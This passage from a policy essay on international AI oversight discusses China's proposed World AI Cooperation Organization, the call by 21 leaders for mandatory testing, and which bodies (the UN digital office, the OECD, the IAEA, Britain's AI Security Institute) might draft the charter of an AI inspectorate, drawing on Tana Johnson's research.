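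China prefers an organization that it would help to lead. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government suggested Shanghai as the headquarters. The proposal emphasised shared technology and coordinated rules more than inspection. Such an organization could later attach conditions to its help, but its early members would probably join for the technology.

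The 21 national leaders who called in September for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body could start without the two countries that have the most important companies to inspect. Ho and colleagues thought a small group of like-minded countries would reach decisions more easily but might have more trouble enlisting others later. This would be a serious drawback for AI, because such a group would probably lack both of those countries.

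### Who would write the charter

In *Organizational Progeny* (2014), the political scientist Tana Johnson found that officials of existing international organizations frequently help governments design new ones. The organizations they help design tend to be harder for governments to control, for instance because states have fewer vetoes or less power over funding. Officials know the subject, have time to write drafts and usually want the new body to be free of the interference they have experienced.

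The finding is partly a correlation, since governments that already want an independent organization may be more likely to invite officials to help design it. The finding also fits some earlier cases better than others. Tolba and his colleagues at UNEP helped start the climate talks and the IPCC, but diplomats from a few governments wrote most of the IAEA's Statute.

The obvious candidates to design an inspectorate for AI are officials at the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. They coordinate the Panel's secretariat, and the office's predecessor provided the secretariat for the Advisory Body, which recommended a new AI office inside the UN. But several governments did not want to entrust the Panel to this office, and they might be even less willing to let it design an inspectorate.

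The OECD's staff have more experience getting information from AI companies, since they run a voluntary reporting system that the G7 countries set up for AI developers. But China is not a member of the OECD. IAEA officials know how to run inspections and protect a state's secrets, although probably few have tested an AI model.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more of the necessary technical knowledge than any of these organizations and is already drafting standards. Its staff are national officials, so Johnson's finding does not directly apply to them, but other governments would want to know whether a charter they drafted served British interests. Officials seconded from several national institutes would have less of this problem, especially if some came from China.
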